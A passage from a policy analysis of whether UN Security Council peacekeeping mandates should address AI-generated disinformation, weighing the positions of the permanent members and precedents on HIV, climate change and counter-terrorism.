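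Unlike hunger, AI is already a subject that Council members discuss in its own right, which helps supporters of mandates. Members have heard from Bengio about loss of control. In the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, governments agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI outside the military field. Missions would therefore not be the Council's only source on AI, and their reports would narrow members' view only if members stopped listening to other sources.

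### Cheap wording on false information

A permanent member that opposes international rules for AI could accept a sentence about fake videos in a mandate while conceding almost nothing. If another member later proposed something broader, the first could answer that the Council had already dealt with AI.

There is no recorded case of a government using peacekeeping or civilian-protection mandates to confine discussion of AI to conflict zones. The nearest parallel is hunger, where China, India and Russia used the existing reports as a reason to refuse more regular ones. Governments have also accepted general wording on technology after the practical parts were removed. According to Security Council Report, they cut the passages on missions from the Council's October 2024 statement on science, along with references to expert advice, partnerships with scientists and the need to "anticipate" scientific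 developments. A month earlier, negotiators of the Pact for the Future removed a separate action on the misuse of digital technologies, including AI, and kept a general commitment to address such risks.

However, the permanent members most opposed to Council action on AI already object openly, so they would gain little from citing a clause in a mandate. At the Council's September 2025 debate, the United States rejected "efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". The Stimson Center reported that Russia said the Council would duplicate work under way elsewhere. By March 2026 the Council had adopted no text specifically on AI, even though opponents had no known mandate clause on AI to cite.

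This argument also understates how much governments concede by accepting the wording. The United States has worked hard to keep "misinformation" and "disinformation" out of mandates, and it presumably would not have done so if it considered such language a harmless concession.

Governments do change their positions, though. The Stimson Center noted that the American statement differed in tone from what the United States had promoted less than a year earlier, when it hosted a Council debate on AI. A narrow text would be most useful to a government that publicly supported international action on AI but preferred to avoid it. Neither the United States nor Russia fits that description now, but either could later.

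### Too many themes under protection of civilians

The last claim is about damage to the protection of civilians. Security Council Report writes that people have periodically worried that a growing number of sub-themes could fragment this agenda, and that members could then pay less attention to whether warring parties obey international humanitarian law, which limits whom they may attack and how. It cites a 2019 paper by the UN humanitarian office, so the concern has been raised inside the UN.

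The law of war needs the attention. The Secretary-General recorded more than 36,000 civilian deaths in armed conflict in 2024. Explosive weapons killed or injured over 67,000 people that year, 89% of them civilians, yet the Council has no general text on war in cities. Norway proposed a presidential statement on the subject in January 2022. Some members, mainly permanent ones, opposed provisions that might create obligations beyond existing law, and Norway suspended the talks, according to Security Council Report. A diplomat with limited time could reasonably spend it on explosive weapons rather than deepfakes.

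Article 36's criticism supports the opposite conclusion, since it found that compliance with the law already took up much of the discussion and that prevention was neglected. Some questions about AI are also questions about the law of war. When an army uses AI to select targets, Council members can ask, without a new theme, whether a person checked the targets and whether the attack spared civilians. Security Council Report recommends a more active approach to new technologies under this agenda item in the same study that describes how badly the Council is protecting civilians.

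This defence has a drawback for anyone worried about wider AI risks. AI disrupts the civilian-protection agenda least when members treat it strictly as a matter of the law of war, but this treatment also ties AI most closely to war. Council members would find it hard to keep the agenda focused while also using it to address AI in general.

### Whether a narrow text prevents a broad one

Supporters of mandates can answer that a narrow start may be the only one available. The Council's broad debates have not produced a clear alternative. In September 2025, speakers covered subjects including autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, online extremism and unequal access to technology. The Stimson Center concluded that the Council would need to refine its focus if it took the subject further. Mandates would at least focus the Council on missions and civilians.

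No rule stops the Council from adopting a general text on a danger it has already mentioned in a mandate, and a member can propose a meeting on loss of control over AI the day after the Council renews a mandate. If mandates did confine the Council's discussion of AI to conflict zones, the cause would be habit, lack of time or political calculation.

The Council's work on small arms shows that general texts and mandate tasks can exist side by side. Members first debated small arms as a separate subject in 1999 and adopted six presidential statements on them by 2007. They then neglected the general subject for several years before adopting their first resolution on it in 2013. Meanwhile, the Council wrote disarmament tasks into mandates from Sierra Leone to the Congo, which did not prevent the 2013 resolution. But small arms began as a general subject and did not grow out of a mandate. Fourteen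 years from first debate to first resolution would also be very slow for AI.

The claim that narrow wording would block a broad text therefore looks weak. A milder version is more convincing. Diplomats have limited time, and if they get results on AI through mandates, they may gradually stop trying elsewhere.

### Telling confinement from slow growth

In the first few years, confinement to conflict zones and slow growth would look much the same. In either case, a handful of mandates would mention AI-generated material and there would be no general text. Its absence would prove little, because permanent members already oppose a general text for other reasons. The following signs would be more informative.

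| What to watch | Sign of confinement | Sign of slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations on a broader text | Members cite mandate wording as a reason to refuse | Members cite it as a precedent |
| Mission reports | They continue to list fake videos and little else | They also cover which tools people used and how companies responded |
| New general texts | AI appears only "in armed conflict" | The Council addresses all governments, or harm outside conflict |
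| Meetings on wider AI risks | They become rarer once mandates mention AI | They continue or become more frequent |
| Closure of a mission | Its wording on AI disappears with it | Similar wording survives in other texts |

Members' statements in negotiations are the best evidence because they can show whether the narrow wording made any difference. They are also the hardest evidence to obtain, since the talks are private.

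The Council's record on cyber threats looks like confinement to counter-terrorism, but its narrow 2017 resolution was probably not what held it back. According to Security Council Report, the Council has dealt with technology most consistently as part of counter-terrorism. As of March 2026, its only resolution to name cybersecurity was the one from February 2017, which is about protecting infrastructure from terrorists. Members also held high-level debates on cyber threats in general in 2021 and 2024. When Russia resisted a larger role for the Council, it argued that the subject belonged in the General Assembly and that nobody could reliably identify who was behind an attack. It did not argue that the Council had settled the matter in 2017.

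## The view that the Council should leave AI and online speech to others

Russia argues, much as it does about cyber threats, that AI belongs in the General Assembly and specialised forums. The United States also wants the Council to do less, but because it opposes global governance of AI by any international body and distrusts official efforts against "misinformation" and "disinformation". A clause on AI in a mandate would therefore have to overcome objections from two permanent members.

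### Russia's preference for other forums

Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy told the Council in July 2023 that a general link between AI and threats to peace was "somewhat far-fetched" (*Statement by Chargé d'Affaires of the Russian Federation Dmitry Polyanskiy*). He wanted scientists to establish first what the risks were and how large, which he thought could take more than a year. He saw the Council's discussion as duplication because experts were already discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva and a General Assembly working group was dealing with digital security. He also read out an AI system's answer to the question, which listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation among the possible threats. He concluded that the AI agreed with him, though its answer hardly supports this.

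Russia has since become more worried about AI, but no more supportive of the Council's involvement. In September 2025 Polyanskiy said that a race to develop AI could bring existential risks, according to TASS's *Russia's permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*. A year later his colleague Alexander Repkin set out the case for other forums at more length, as the Russian legal news agency RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports. He said that Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats on the Council, and that its Western members might use their weight to impose an approach that preserved their lead in AI.

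Repkin wanted governments to discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks in the Global Mechanism, the UN body that replaced the Assembly's working group. For autonomous weapons he preferred the expert group in Geneva, which had just agreed on a report with a working definition of such weapons. He did not object to international talks on AI, including its military uses, provided the talks were between governments, open to all and based on consensus. Russia also opposes any supranational body to oversee AI.

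The argument from expertise is good where the task is to write detailed rules, because the Geneva group has existed since 2016, while elected Council members leave after two years. But specialised forums can be as deadlocked as the Council. The Geneva group works by consensus, and in November 2026 about 100 countries failed to start negotiations there on a binding treaty, according to Global Issues.

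Repkin's warning about Western dominance is less convincing. In 2026 Western countries hold at most six of the 15 seats, and Russia can veto any resolution they propose. Western countries have more influence over what the Council discusses, because a veto cannot stop a meeting and each month's president can choose topics for discussion.

Russia has pursued its own AI policy in the Assembly, where in November 2026 it won an economic committee vote on a resolution against a few countries or companies monopolising AI. The text excludes military uses. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), a Russian state media report. So Russia asks for consensus on AI but will accept a divided vote when it has enough votes to win.

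### China and the countries without a vote

China's position is closer to Russia's on cyber threats than on AI. When the Council discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals in November 2024, China called the subject "highly specialized and technical" and suggested that other platforms would suit it better, according to Security Council Report.

China objects mainly to a few countries making the rules for AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council this in December 2024 and also opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). In September 2026 he said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that developing countries needed a greater say, and he criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).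 That criticism seems aimed more at American technology policy than at the Council.

Fu wanted a global framework for AI soon, and in 2025 China's vice foreign minister told the Council that countries urgently needed consensus on one, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). So China, unlike the United States, wants international rules, but it wants many more countries to help write them than sit on the Council.

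Of the UN's 193 members, 178 have no vote in the Council at any one time. Egypt raised this problem in a 2024 debate on cyber threats, arguing that the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body". The Council normally responds to particular conflicts, but it can also impose general duties on every state, as it did in resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction. Egypt's objection would apply directly to Morocco's idea of a similar approach to AI, but much less to a mandate, which creates no general rules.

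Mandates raise a different problem of fairness, because a clause on AI would bring outside scrutiny to the Congo or South Sudan but not to the countries where companies build the most advanced systems. African leaders already see AI as unequal. At the September 2025 debate, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Sierra Leone's foreign minister compared AI with earlier technologies that had harmed Africa, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Neither is reported to have asked the Council to drop the subject. But a host government could reasonably ask why the Council should concern itself with its citizens' posts and not with the companies that made the software.

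### Sharing the work with the Assembly

Supporters of a Council role start from Article 24 of the Charter. Slovenia, Denmark, France and Greece recalled the Council's "primary responsibility" for peace and security in a joint statement in December 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. In September 2026, France argued more specifically that advanced AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

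This is a sound answer to the claim that AI lies entirely outside the Council's mandate, but it does not make the Council the right place to write rules for AI companies. The Council has primary but not exclusive responsibility for peace and security, and Article 11 allows the Assembly to consider general principles of cooperation in that area and recommend them to governments.

Supporters can also cite the presidential statement of October 2024, in which all five permanent members accepted that the Council should consider scientific advances more systematically. The statement is weaker support than it looks, because Russia said at the adoption meeting that discussing "a new generation of soldiers" was not the Council's role. The United States accepted the statement under the Biden administration, and US policy on AI has changed since.

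Governments have worked out a possible division of labour in their debates on cyber threats. The Assembly continues to develop the rules, while the Council monitors threats, deals with serious incidents and takes the rules into account in its work on particular countries. The Assembly's working groups have already produced 11 voluntary norms for states and a directory of official contacts for serious incidents, which more than 120 countries had joined by October 2025.

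In June 2024 South Korea spoke for this approach on behalf of 63 countries, including the United States under Biden, and the European Union. Switzerland, which favoured a more active Council, agreed that the General Assembly should set rules of behaviour. Brazil opposed another general forum on cyber issues but accepted that the Council might have to respond to "specific cyber incidents" that affected peace. Germany went further and wanted the Council to investigate cyber conflicts. Most of these governments disagree more about how serious an incident must be before the Council takes it up than about who should write the rules.

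The same division is harder to apply to AI because the Assembly has had less time to do its part and the Council has no agreed baselines to apply yet. In August 2025 the Assembly settled the terms for a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In November 2026 Guterres recommended both in a Council debate, saying that the Dialogue "gives every country a voice" and that governments should use it and the panel to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

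A mission doesn't need them for its own work, though. It can report that a cloned voice led to an attack on a village even if governments haven't yet agreed on how companies should test their models.

### The United States on AI governance and "disinformation"

Moving AI from the Council to the Assembly would not satisfy the United States. At the September 2025 debate, South Korea's president and Britain's deputy prime minister were among those who called for formal controls on military AI. Klare (2025) reports in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that the United States used the same debate to reject "all efforts by international bodies" at global governance, not only the Council's. It also argued that too much regulation could stifle innovation and concentrate power further, according to CADE.

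This is consistent with President Trump's view that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulations. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) contrasts that view with China's rules on algorithms and the labelling of AI-generated content. The United States does make some international arrangements, and the Center on International Cooperation describes one, a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. But a government that prefers narrow deals has little reason to want a UN body involved.

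The American objection to the words "misinformation" and "disinformation" comes from domestic politics. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed executive order 14149 on freedom of speech. In it he accused the previous administration of suppressing Americans' lawful speech on the pretext of fighting misinformation and disinformation. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation and made a similar accusation.

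Neither decision was about peacekeeping. But American diplomats tried to take both terms out of the South Sudan mandate in the same month, April 2025, so the domestic policy is the most likely explanation.

The 2026 mandate for South Sudan covers incitement but no longer covers hate speech. This also resembles American constitutional law, which protects most hateful speech but not incitement to imminent violence, though the resemblance could be a coincidence.

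The United States raised concerns about censorship in the Council before the Trump administration's policy. At the July 2023 meeting, it warned against using AI to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Russia's Polyanskiy replied by accusing American intelligence services of manipulating social media companies' moderation algorithms. Each government has presented itself as defending free speech against the other, so it is hard to see either's position as purely principled.

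### The risk to critics

The free-speech objection is stronger when human rights are the starting point. Someone has to decide which statements are false, and in a country with a peacekeeping mission, that may be a government with a lot to hide.

In September 2023, for example, the Congolese authorities arrested Stanis Bujakera, a journalist for Reuters and the magazine *Jeune Afrique*, over an article that linked military intelligence to the killing of an opposition politician. In March 2024 a court convicted him on charges that included forgery and spreading false rumours, and sentenced him to six months in prison. He had already served that time and left prison the next day.

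MONUSCO had a mandate to counter disinformation throughout this period, but the prosecutors relied on Congolese law, and there is no sign that the Council's wording influenced them. No government appears to have cited a mission's mandate as grounds for punishing a critic. The case shows only that a host government may already treat inconvenient reporting as false information and could find the Council's wording useful.

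A government could also misuse what a mission tells it. MONUSCO gave the Congolese authorities information about specific incidents of hate speech and harassment against women running for office, according to Security Council Report's account of a November 2023 expert meeting. The aim was to protect the candidates, but if a mission instead passed on the names of people who had spread false stories about the army, the government could imprison them.

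AI would let missions collect much more of this material. Guterres warned the Council in 2023 that AI could "enable new levels of authoritarian surveillance".

The UN replies that its policies, which are based on human rights law, already limit what missions may do. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a restriction on expression must have a basis in law and be necessary for a purpose such as protecting other people's rights or national security.

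These limits are reasonable protection against a mission that goes too far, but they do little to restrain a host government, since one that jails journalists is already disregarding the covenant.

Careful drafting could reduce the risk. The Council could ask a mission to report fabricated recordings connected with violence, which is a much smaller category than disinformation and requires fewer judgments about opinions. Staff would still need some judgment, because satirists also make fake recordings. The Council could also tell the mission not to give the authorities anyone's name without first assessing the danger to that person.

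### Which objectors accept wording in mandates

All three governments have accepted language on false information in mandates, though not in the same form.

| Country | Position on a general Council role on AI | Record on false information in mandates |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Prefers the Assembly and specialised forums | Voted for the Congo mandate in 2025; abstained on South Sudan in 2025 and 2026 |
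| China | Takes part in debates but wants broader participation in making rules | Same votes as Russia |
| United States | Opposes global governance of AI in any UN body | Drafts such language itself, without "misinformation" or "disinformation" |

Russia and China do not seem to have objected to the older terms. In December 2025 they first wanted to extend the Congo mandate unchanged, which would have kept both terms. Their abstentions on South Sudan are not known to have been related to false information. A mandate covers one country whose government has agreed to host the mission, and it imposes no rules on Russian or Chinese companies, so neither government has to give up its general position on AI.

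Their support has limits. In 2021 China argued that missions should consult host countries before using technology for surveillance, and should not harm those countries' "national, public and information security". Some governments use "information security" to cover both attacks on computers and online content that could influence public opinion. At an informal meeting on AI in April 2025, one member, which Security Council Report does not name, opposed using AI to interfere in other states' internal affairs. China would probably accept a clause on deepfakes that endanger peacekeepers more readily than one that had a mission use AI to monitor a country's social media.

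Russia objects to the Council encroaching on the Assembly's special committee, which considers policy for peacekeeping as a whole. A text on AI for every mission would raise that objection, but a clause for the Congo alone would largely avoid it. Russia might also dislike a clause that asked missions to identify who made a fake, given its own links to some of the campaigns against peacekeepers.

The United States can accept instructions to UN staff and demands on armed groups abroad, because neither restricts American companies or citizens. A drafter could describe a deepfake as "falsified information", a term the United States chose, and leave out AI governance. American diplomats would be much more likely to resist a request that missions report which company's model produced a recording and whether its safeguards had failed. But that information would be among the most useful to Council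 members who want to learn about AI risks beyond the mission's area.

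## Whether mandate wording has led to wider Council action before

Supporters of mandates expect practical wording for missions to lead gradually to general texts, while critics expect it to replace them. The Council's record on AI is too short to show which view is right, but members have dealt with disease, climate change and terrorists' use of technology for much longer. In each case the Council adopted some practical wording, and members later tried to go further.

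Wider Council action may follow mandate wording without resulting from it, so the order of events proves little by itself. The evidence is stronger if later drafters borrowed that wording or built on what it had achieved, and if no other explanation fits as well.

### From HIV to Ebola and COVID-19

The Council's first debate on a health problem, held in January 2000 during an American presidency, covered a broad subject, the effects of AIDS on peace and security in Africa. Resolution 1308, adopted that July, was much narrower. In it the Council warned that the pandemic might endanger stability if unchecked, but its practical requests were mostly about peacekeepers. It asked for better prevention training and for voluntary, confidential testing and counselling for the people whom governments sent on missions. Peacekeepers could catch HIV while deployed and take it home, and could infect people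 they had come to protect.

Eleven years later, in resolution 1983, the Council encouraged missions to include HIV prevention and care in their wider work, such as disarming fighters and reforming security services. This extended the Council's work on HIV from peacekeepers to the people around them, but only in places with a mission.

In September 2014, the Council adopted resolution 2177 on Ebola, declaring a disease outbreak a threat to international peace and security for the first time. Ebola had by then killed more than 2,000 people in West Africa, and the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had written to the UN for help. More than 130 countries co-sponsored the resolution, and all 15 Council members voted for it.

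There is little sign that resolution 1308, on HIV, led to resolution 2177, on Ebola. Resolution 2177 opens with references to the Council's recent decisions on Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire, not to its work on HIV. Both countries had peacekeeping missions. Three days before adopting resolution 2177, the Council had extended the mission in Liberia for only a few months, because the outbreak had upset plans to change it. Members also feared that Ebola could undo years of peacebuilding. The missions therefore probably made Ebola seem more like the Council's business, because of what the UN stood to lose in Liberia. The HIV debates may have helped a little by making disease a less surprising subject for the Council.

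The scale of an emergency does not explain the Council's choice of words either. When the Council adopted resolution 2532 on 1 July 2020, COVID-19 had killed more than 500,000 people, compared with about 11,000 in the whole West African Ebola epidemic. Yet the Council called COVID-19 only "likely to endanger" peace, a weaker phrase than its finding on Ebola six years before. It also took more than three months to agree on a text after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, largely because the United States and China disagreed about whether to mention that organization.

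The two emergencies differed most in their politics. In 2014 the affected governments wanted help and no permanent member had much reason to resist. In 2020 two permanent members were blaming each other over the outbreak, and they agreed mainly on measures about wars. The Council demanded an end to fighting in the conflicts on its agenda, called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days, and asked missions to help host governments contain the disease.

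The Council could respond to a serious AI accident in either way. It might act quickly without a clause in any mandate, as it did on Ebola. But if the system came from an American or Chinese company, the two governments could argue about blame again, and a paragraph on deepfakes in the Congo mandate would be unlikely to prevent that.

### Climate wording in mandates

The Council has discussed climate change since 2007. Its only general text is a presidential statement from July 2011, according to Security Council Report's *Climate, Peace and Security* (2025). In it, members noted that the Secretary-General's reports should cover the possible security effects of climate change where these were driving a conflict or making a mandate harder to carry out. The general wording therefore came before work on particular countries and pointed towards it.

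The practical wording dates mainly from March 2017, when the Council adopted resolution 2349 on the Lake Chad region, where the armed group Boko Haram was fighting the armies of several countries. The Council recognised that climate change, among other factors, was affecting the region's stability through drought, water scarcity and food insecurity, and that governments and the UN needed to assess and manage these risks. The resolution was not a mandate, because the region had no peacekeeping mission. But in 2018 members used similar wording in resolutions on the missions in Somalia, Mali and Darfur. By January 2026, 11 missions reflected climate concerns, according to the Danish Institute for International Studies' *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026).

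Missions and Council members also changed how they worked. The mission in Somalia was the first to appoint an environmental security adviser, according to Climate Diplomacy. An informal expert group on climate first met in November 2020, also to discuss Somalia. All 15 Council members attended, as did four of the five countries about to join. During 2025 the group discussed Afghanistan, Haiti, Libya and several parts of Africa, often shortly before the Council met on them or renewed a mandate. That December it made its second field visit, six days in Chad, according to Building Trust, a website on Slovenia's Council term.

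Up to this point, climate wording had followed much the same path that supporters hope an AI clause will take. It appeared in a text on one region, spread to several missions and gave an expert group something to work on, all in less than four years.

In December 2021 Ireland and Niger tried to go further with a general resolution that asked the Council to consider climate risks throughout its work on preventing conflict and in its peace operations. Twelve Council members voted for the draft and 113 UN member states supported it, but Russia vetoed it. Neither China nor India supported it. According to the Associated Press, China's ambassador said that the Council did not need "a political show".

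The mandates had given Ireland and Niger an existing practice to build on, which probably helped to bring the draft about but did not help it pass. According to the Danish institute, opponents argued that the resolution would shift climate funding and measures away from developing countries and infringe on national sovereignty. They were also generally reluctant to widen the definition of peace and security. Evidence from Somalia or Mali that drought made a mission's work harder did not address those objections, because a government could accept it and still think that climate policy belonged outside the Council.

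The critics' argument predicts that the mandates would also make a general text harder to get. China has come closest to using the mandates to oppose one. At a briefing in November 2025, its delegate suggested that the Council study climate and security "on a case-by-case basis" in conflicts already on its agenda, according to the United Nations. That could give China a polite reason to refuse anything broader, but China and Russia have consistently called climate change mainly a development issue, so their objection does not depend on the mandates. China's suggestion looks more like a concession, since it accepts that climate can matter to the Council in particular places.

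### Climate wording in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said there was "no justification" for Russia's veto and called the climate crisis a security crisis, according to TRENDS MENA. But by late 2025, Security Council Report listed the United States with China and Russia as having strong reservations. At the November briefing, the American representative wanted the UN to go "back to basics".

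This change has put existing mandate wording at risk, most clearly in South Sudan. Other members managed to keep the phrase "climate change" in that mandate in 2025, but in April 2026 it was replaced with "environmental change, flooding and drought".

This was only partly a defeat. Three months earlier, the Danish institute had suggested that members refer in some cases to floods, droughts or food shortages instead of climate change, because missions might then be able to keep dealing with the risks. A mission can move a base away from a flood plain whatever the Council thinks causes the floods. But the new phrase is much less useful to a member that wants the Council to take up climate change itself, because the phrase no longer mentions it.

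Calling deepfakes "falsified information" to satisfy the United States would have a similar drawback. Members could repeat the phrase in every mandate for ten years, and the Council would still not have mentioned AI.

Many governments still support work on climate. The informal group of governments that promotes the subject at the UN has more than 80 members, according to UNDP (2026). Nine of the Council's 15 members in 2025 had pledged to bring climate into its work systematically. Many elected members have tried to strengthen the climate wording in Council texts, but some permanent members have resisted.

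The institute now advises supporters to protect the wording they have instead of pursuing a general resolution. This resembles the milder form of the critics' prediction, in which diplomats settle for mandates and stop trying elsewhere. But the reason here is that supporters tried for a general resolution and failed, and they would very probably fail again under current American policy. Wording in mandates is not fully secure either, since the UN political mission in Somalia, where the Council's climate work was most advanced, is due to close in 2026.

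### Technology in counter-terrorism

Counter-terrorism is a less direct comparison, because the early wording was not in a mandate. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council adopted resolution 1373, which imposed duties on every state. The resolution also called on governments to exchange information faster, including on terrorists' use of communications technologies, and set up the Counter-Terrorism Committee, on which all Council members sit. The case is still useful for testing whether wording on one danger leads to wider action on the technology behind it.

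Within counter-terrorism, the wording spread a long way. Security Council Report describes these steps, among others:

- In 2013, with resolution 2129, the Council noted that terrorists were using the internet and other technologies for incitement, recruitment, financing and planning.
- In February 2017 it named cybersecurity in resolution 2341, as one of several ways to protect critical infrastructure from terrorists.
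- Later that year, in resolution 2370, it condemned the flow of weapons to terrorist groups, including drones and their parts.
- In 2019, with resolution 2462, it turned to mobile payments, virtual assets and crowdfunding.
- In 2021, when it renewed the mandate of the committee's expert staff, it referred to "other emerging technologies" as well.

The Council adopted resolution 2341, the one on cybersecurity, more than 15 years after resolution 1373. Resolution 1373 probably contributed, because it created a committee, and later a permanent staff, to follow what terrorists did. The committee held briefings on protecting infrastructure in 2014 and 2015. Ukraine then organised an informal meeting on the subject in November 2016 and, as Council president, the debate at which members adopted resolution 2341. Ukraine had its own reasons, since hackers had cut off part of its electricity supply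 in December 2015.

Since 2021 the committee has developed the subject mainly through non-binding texts. In October 2022, under India's chairmanship, it adopted the Delhi Declaration on terrorists' use of new technologies and promised guidance on the main themes. The Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles on drones followed in December 2023, and the Algeria Guiding Principles on financial technology in January 2025. As of March 2026, the committee had not produced the guidance on the internet and other communications technologies. Security Council Report suggests this may be because the subject is politically sensitive and lacks well-developed international standards. For drones and financial technology, the committee could draw on work by the UN's civil aviation agency and by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. AI is closer to the internet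 in both respects, so guidance on it would probably be slow too.

Outside counter-terrorism, the wording on cybersecurity did not lead to wider Council action. After the Council's first open debate on the subject in June 2021, Estonia sounded out members on a draft presidential statement. The draft apparently expressed concern about malicious uses of digital technology and noted that states' existing legal obligations applied online. Members generally supported its aims, but Estonia gave up on it after they disagreed about the language on international law and some worried that a Council text would interfere with negotiations in the General Assembly.

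Estonia's draft recognised the progress made by the Assembly's expert and working groups. Security Council Report's description of the draft does not mention resolution 2341. That is understandable, since the resolution is about terrorists and the hardest arguments about cyberattacks are about what states may do to one another. Russia and the United States can both condemn a terrorist who attacks a power station, but agreed language on terrorism does not settle their disagreement about when a cyberattack by a government counts as an armed attack that justifies self-defence.

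The permanent members might similarly all condemn what armed groups do with AI but disagree about what American companies or China's army do with it.

### The September 2026 statement on terrorism

On 11 September 2026, 25 years after the attacks on the United States, the Council adopted the presidential statement on terrorism that members had been negotiating that month. It had welcomed the Delhi Declaration in a presidential statement in December 2022, as ThePrint reported, and adopted another on terrorism in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Presidential Statement* (2025). Reports that called the 2026 statement the first on counter-terrorism in five years, including Mehta (2026), in *Together, We Hunted Down Bin Laden*, are therefore wrong or depend on a narrow definition.

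In the new statement, Council members expressed deep concern about terrorists' growing use of new technologies, particularly the internet and other communications technologies. They also recognised that innovation could help to counter terrorism, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026). They described the use of drones to attack critical infrastructure and public places, and to smuggle drugs and arms.

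The passage on drones in the 2026 statement closely resembles earlier texts. In resolution 2617 (2021), the Council noted that terrorists were misusing drones to attack government and commercial infrastructure and public places. In the Delhi Declaration, the committee described attacks on critical infrastructure and public places and added smuggling, and the 2026 statement covers the same misuses. This is the clearest example in the three cases of wording moving from one text to another, including from a committee's non-binding declaration to a statement by the full Council, but the wording stayed within counter-terrorism.

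It is less clear whether the Council has named AI in this setting. Xinhua's account of the presidential statement does not mention it. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* quotes what it calls a press statement, adopted the same day, that lists AI with drones, satellites and social media. The quoted words do not match anything in Xinhua's account, so they may come from a different text or from someone's remarks at the meeting. If the Council did leave AI out of the presidential statement, it did so even though the committee's staff already follow generative AI and deepfakes, and members agree about technology more easily in counter-terrorism than in the rest of the Council's work.

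### What the cases have in common

| | Disease | Climate change | Terrorists' use of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early practical wording | Resolution 1308 (2000), on HIV and peacekeepers | Resolution 2349 (2017), then mission mandates from 2018 | Resolution 1373 (2001), on sharing information |
| What followed | Ebola declared a threat to peace; weaker wording on COVID-19 | Expert group and advisers; veto of a general resolution | Cybersecurity named in 2017; non-binding guidance; no general text on cybersecurity |
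| Time taken | 14 years to Ebola, 20 to COVID-19 | Under four years to the expert group, under five to the veto | Over 15 years to resolution 2341 |
| Did the early wording cause it? | Probably not | Largely, for the expert group and the attempted resolution | Partly, within counter-terrorism |

Practical mandate wording spread fairly well within its own subject but did not lead to a general text on the larger subject. The Council did go further on Ebola, but an emergency and an unusual degree of agreement explain that better than anything members had written about peacekeepers. The wording on climate and cybersecurity does not seem to have caused the later failures, because the governments that objected had other, long-held reasons.

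In these cases, the Council also took up the general subject first, whereas supporters of an AI clause would start with mandates. Members debated AIDS in Africa before they wrote about peacekeepers' health, and they adopted a general statement on climate before putting the subject into mandates. The protection of civilians followed the same order. The Council adopted its first general resolution on the subject in September 1999, and the following month it gave the mission in Sierra Leone the first explicit mandate to protect civilians. General texts seem to lead to mandates at least as often as mandates lead to general texts.

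False information is a partial exception. The Council went from the Abyei mandate to two general texts, Brazil's statement and resolution 2686, in just over a year. This was much faster than any of the three cases above, and supporters can fairly cite it. However, Brazil's statement came too soon after the mandate for the force's experience to have influenced it, and both texts dealt with false information mainly as a danger to peacekeeping.

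Three cases are too few to establish a rule. They are well known partly because members fought over them in public, and there may be quieter examples in which mandate wording slowly changed governments' minds. Negotiations are private, so outsiders often cannot tell whether an earlier text led a diplomat to accept a phrase. The climate case also depended on a single vote. If Russia had abstained in December 2021, the Council would have had a general resolution on climate less than five years after the Lake Chad text, and climate would now be the best example for supporters of the mandate route.

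## Which AI risks a mission mandate can reach

Mandate wording has mostly spread within the subject where it started, so it matters how much of AI a mission could deal with in the first place. Critics of the mandate route think the answer is very little, while supporters expect missions to see the effects of systems built elsewhere. Both claims are easier to judge against particular cases, by asking the same five questions of each:

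- Is there a mission in the place where the harm occurs?
- Does its mandate address whoever is responsible?
- Can the mission observe the harm?
- Can it do anything about it?
- Could its report support a finding by the Council, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace?

The question about Article 39 is only about evidence. A permanent member could still veto a resolution containing an Article 39 finding, however good the mission's report was.

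Two of the six cases in the table are events of 2026: the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and a pause in training at OpenAI. The other four are kinds of attack, and the answers for them are based on a typical example of each.

| Case | Mission there? | Addresses those responsible? | Can observe? | Can act? | Article 39? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made video inciting attacks on a mission | Yes | Often | The video, but perhaps not the use of AI | Yes | Doubtful |
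| AI-assisted drone attacks on civilians near a mission | Yes | Usually | The attack, but perhaps not the use of AI | A little | Possibly |
| Strike on the school in Minab | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI-assisted cyberattack across borders | Sometimes | Rarely | Only the effects | A little | Possibly, if severe |
| AI help with a biological weapon | Only by chance | Rarely | An outbreak, but not its origin | A little | Possibly, after an outbreak |
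| OpenAI's research model | No | No | No | No | No |

### Videos and drones near a mission

A fake video that urges a crowd to attack peacekeepers is the easiest case. The mission is the target, so its staff will probably hear about it quickly. They can respond as they would to any other false story and keep patrols away from the crowd.

The Council regularly makes demands of armed groups and governments in a mission's area, but its mandates seldom mention others responsible for AI harms, such as a propagandist working from another country or the company whose software made the propagandist's video. According to OpenCanada, the AI models used in conflict zones come from private companies, mainly in the United States. A mandate addressed to the parties to a conflict therefore almost always leaves out the tool's maker.

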